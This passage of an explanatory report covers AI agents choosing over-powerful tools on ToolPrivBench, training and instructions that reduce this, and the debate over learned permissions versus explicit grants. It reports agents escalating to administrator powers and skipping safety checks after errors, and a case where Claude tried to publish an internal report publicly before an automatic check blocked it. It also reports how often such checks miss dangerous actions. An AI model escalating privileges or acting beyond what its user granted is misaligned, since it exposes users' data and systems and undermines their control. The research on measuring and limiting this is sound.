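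Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 65% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Models released since then may behave differently. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 tasks, but errors led it to switch to a powerful tool in 13 tasks after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. The models were especially prone to using administrator powers and skipping safety checks, and less likely to choose a tool that affected more people or systems than necessary.

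Agents might choose overly powerful tools partly because they don't know which tools are powerful. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, labelled each tool in ToolPrivBench, for example "administer, cost 8/10". They compared these labels with an instruction to use the least powerful tool that would work and, after an error, to retry it or try others at the same level. In their version of ToolPrivBench, each ordinary tool fails the first time and works the second, so no agent needs a powerful one. The results for Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, are typical of the models that benefited most.

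| What the agent receives | Uses a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one | Uses a powerful tool at any point | Completes the task without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38% | 77% | 19% |
| Labels | 19% | 73% | 22% |
| Instruction | 10% | 54% | 40% |
| Labels and instruction | 3% | 39% | 51% |

Labels halved the rate on ToolPrivBench's own measure, but they mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. The agent tried all three ordinary tools, got an error each time, and then used a powerful one. For another model, DeepSeek-v3.2, labels cut early use of powerful tools from 19% to 6%, but use at any point rose from 63% to 71%. The instruction did more to prevent escalation, probably because it also told agents to retry. Irrelevant labels that gave a tool's response time had no such benefit, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the improvement.

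A low rate of powerful tool use can also mean that an agent gives up. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a powerful tool early in only 1.5% of tasks, but it completed only 20% of all tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once and then reported the errors. A user might well prefer an error report to a direct write to the database, although trying an ordinary tool a second time would have worked.

The rates also depend on the setup. Parkinson and colleagues measured 13% for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 56% in the original study. Their version of this model often called tools that did not exist, which ended the task before the model could escalate.

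Training can reduce excess authority, at least on tasks that resemble those used in training. Yang and colleagues report that their method reduced it substantially. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) describes training a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 1,500 tasks. For each task, Tu and Tu specified how much authority was sufficient on six scales, including changing data, reading secrets and reaching outside systems. The model earned points for completing the task and lost points for exceeding those levels.

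On 500 new tasks, the share of attempts that succeeded safely rose from 64% to 98%, and the share with excess authority fell from 4.6% to 0.8%. These results came from the best of three training runs. The other two reached only about 86% on a smaller set of tasks. On ToolPrivBench, the training made no measurable difference. The model used a powerful tool too early in 45.2% of tasks before training and 45.0% after. Tu and Tu then trained it on 400 more tasks, half of them modelled on ToolPrivBench, and the rate fell to 38%. Adding an explicit instruction to limit its privileges lowered the rate to 27%.

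The model seems to have learned behaviours for particular kinds of task more than a general way to judge how much authority is enough. Tu and Tu had to decide what each task required before they could penalise the model for exceeding it, so the model didn't discover the limits from examples of permitted behaviour.

### Learned permissions or explicit grants?

People who favour learned permissions point out that an agent may need dozens of pieces of data or hundreds of commands to finish a job, and nobody can list them all in advance. Wu and colleagues argue that constantly asking the user for permission defeats the purpose of delegating the work. Learned permissions can also fit individual preferences. One user may be willing to share fitness records but not tax records, while another feels the opposite, so a fixed rule would suit only one of them.

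The opposing case is that an agent can predict that a user would agree to something without the user having agreed to it. Suppose an agent has uploaded reports to a company drive 50 times, and the drive fails. The user has never refused to let it publish a report on a public website, because the agent has never proposed it. If the agent treats the lack of a refusal as permission, it is acting on its own guess about a question the user has never considered. Anthropic describes a real case like this among its own staff, in which Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an internal upload failed. An automatic check blocked the attempt, and the user was asked about it.

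Explicit grants also make it easier to establish who is responsible. Surapani and colleagues want every consequential action to be traceable to a person, to fall within what that person delegated, and to be open to challenge afterwards. If an agent shares a medical record because its user once approved sharing a running route, it is hard to say who authorised sharing the record.

Supporters of learned permissions reply that explicit approval often involves no real decision either. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode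 and only flagged sessions were included. An outside test that Tu and Tu cite found that an earlier version of the check missed as many as 81% of the actions it should have blocked, so its performance depends heavily on the cases tested.

Written rules can be too crude as well. In Noyan's experiment, rules taken from the company's policy would have blocked 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks in three departments, while removing only 12% to 14% of the risk left by those departments' role limits.

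But an agent could get explicit grants without asking about every command. It could ask for approval of a plan that names the repositories it will change and the people it will write to, and then carry out the steps without further questions. It would have to ask again if it needed something outside the plan. Users rejected 39% of plans, which suggests that people think harder about a few large decisions than about many small ones.

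Much of the disagreement also depends on whether the software uses predictions to grant actions or only to refuse them or ask about them. As with mined policies, wrongly granting an action is usually harder to correct than wrongly refusing one, especially when the action is hard to reverse. This is why Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

Automatic grants can also distort the history they were inferred from, just as stored default refusals can lead a policy miner to infer the wrong rules later. The history should therefore record the user's answers separately from the program's guesses.

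In the proposal by Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, the owner sets a small amount of authority that the agent always holds and an outer limit that it may never exceed. Between the two, the agent can obtain extra authority that expires automatically after a short time. Each grant deducts an amount the agent can see from a limited budget. If the agent keeps requesting the same permission, the system asks the owner whether to make it permanent. The proposal therefore makes modest use of the record of past requests, to show the owner which decision to make next. Nobody has yet tested how well this works, and it depends on owners choosing sensible limits and deductions.
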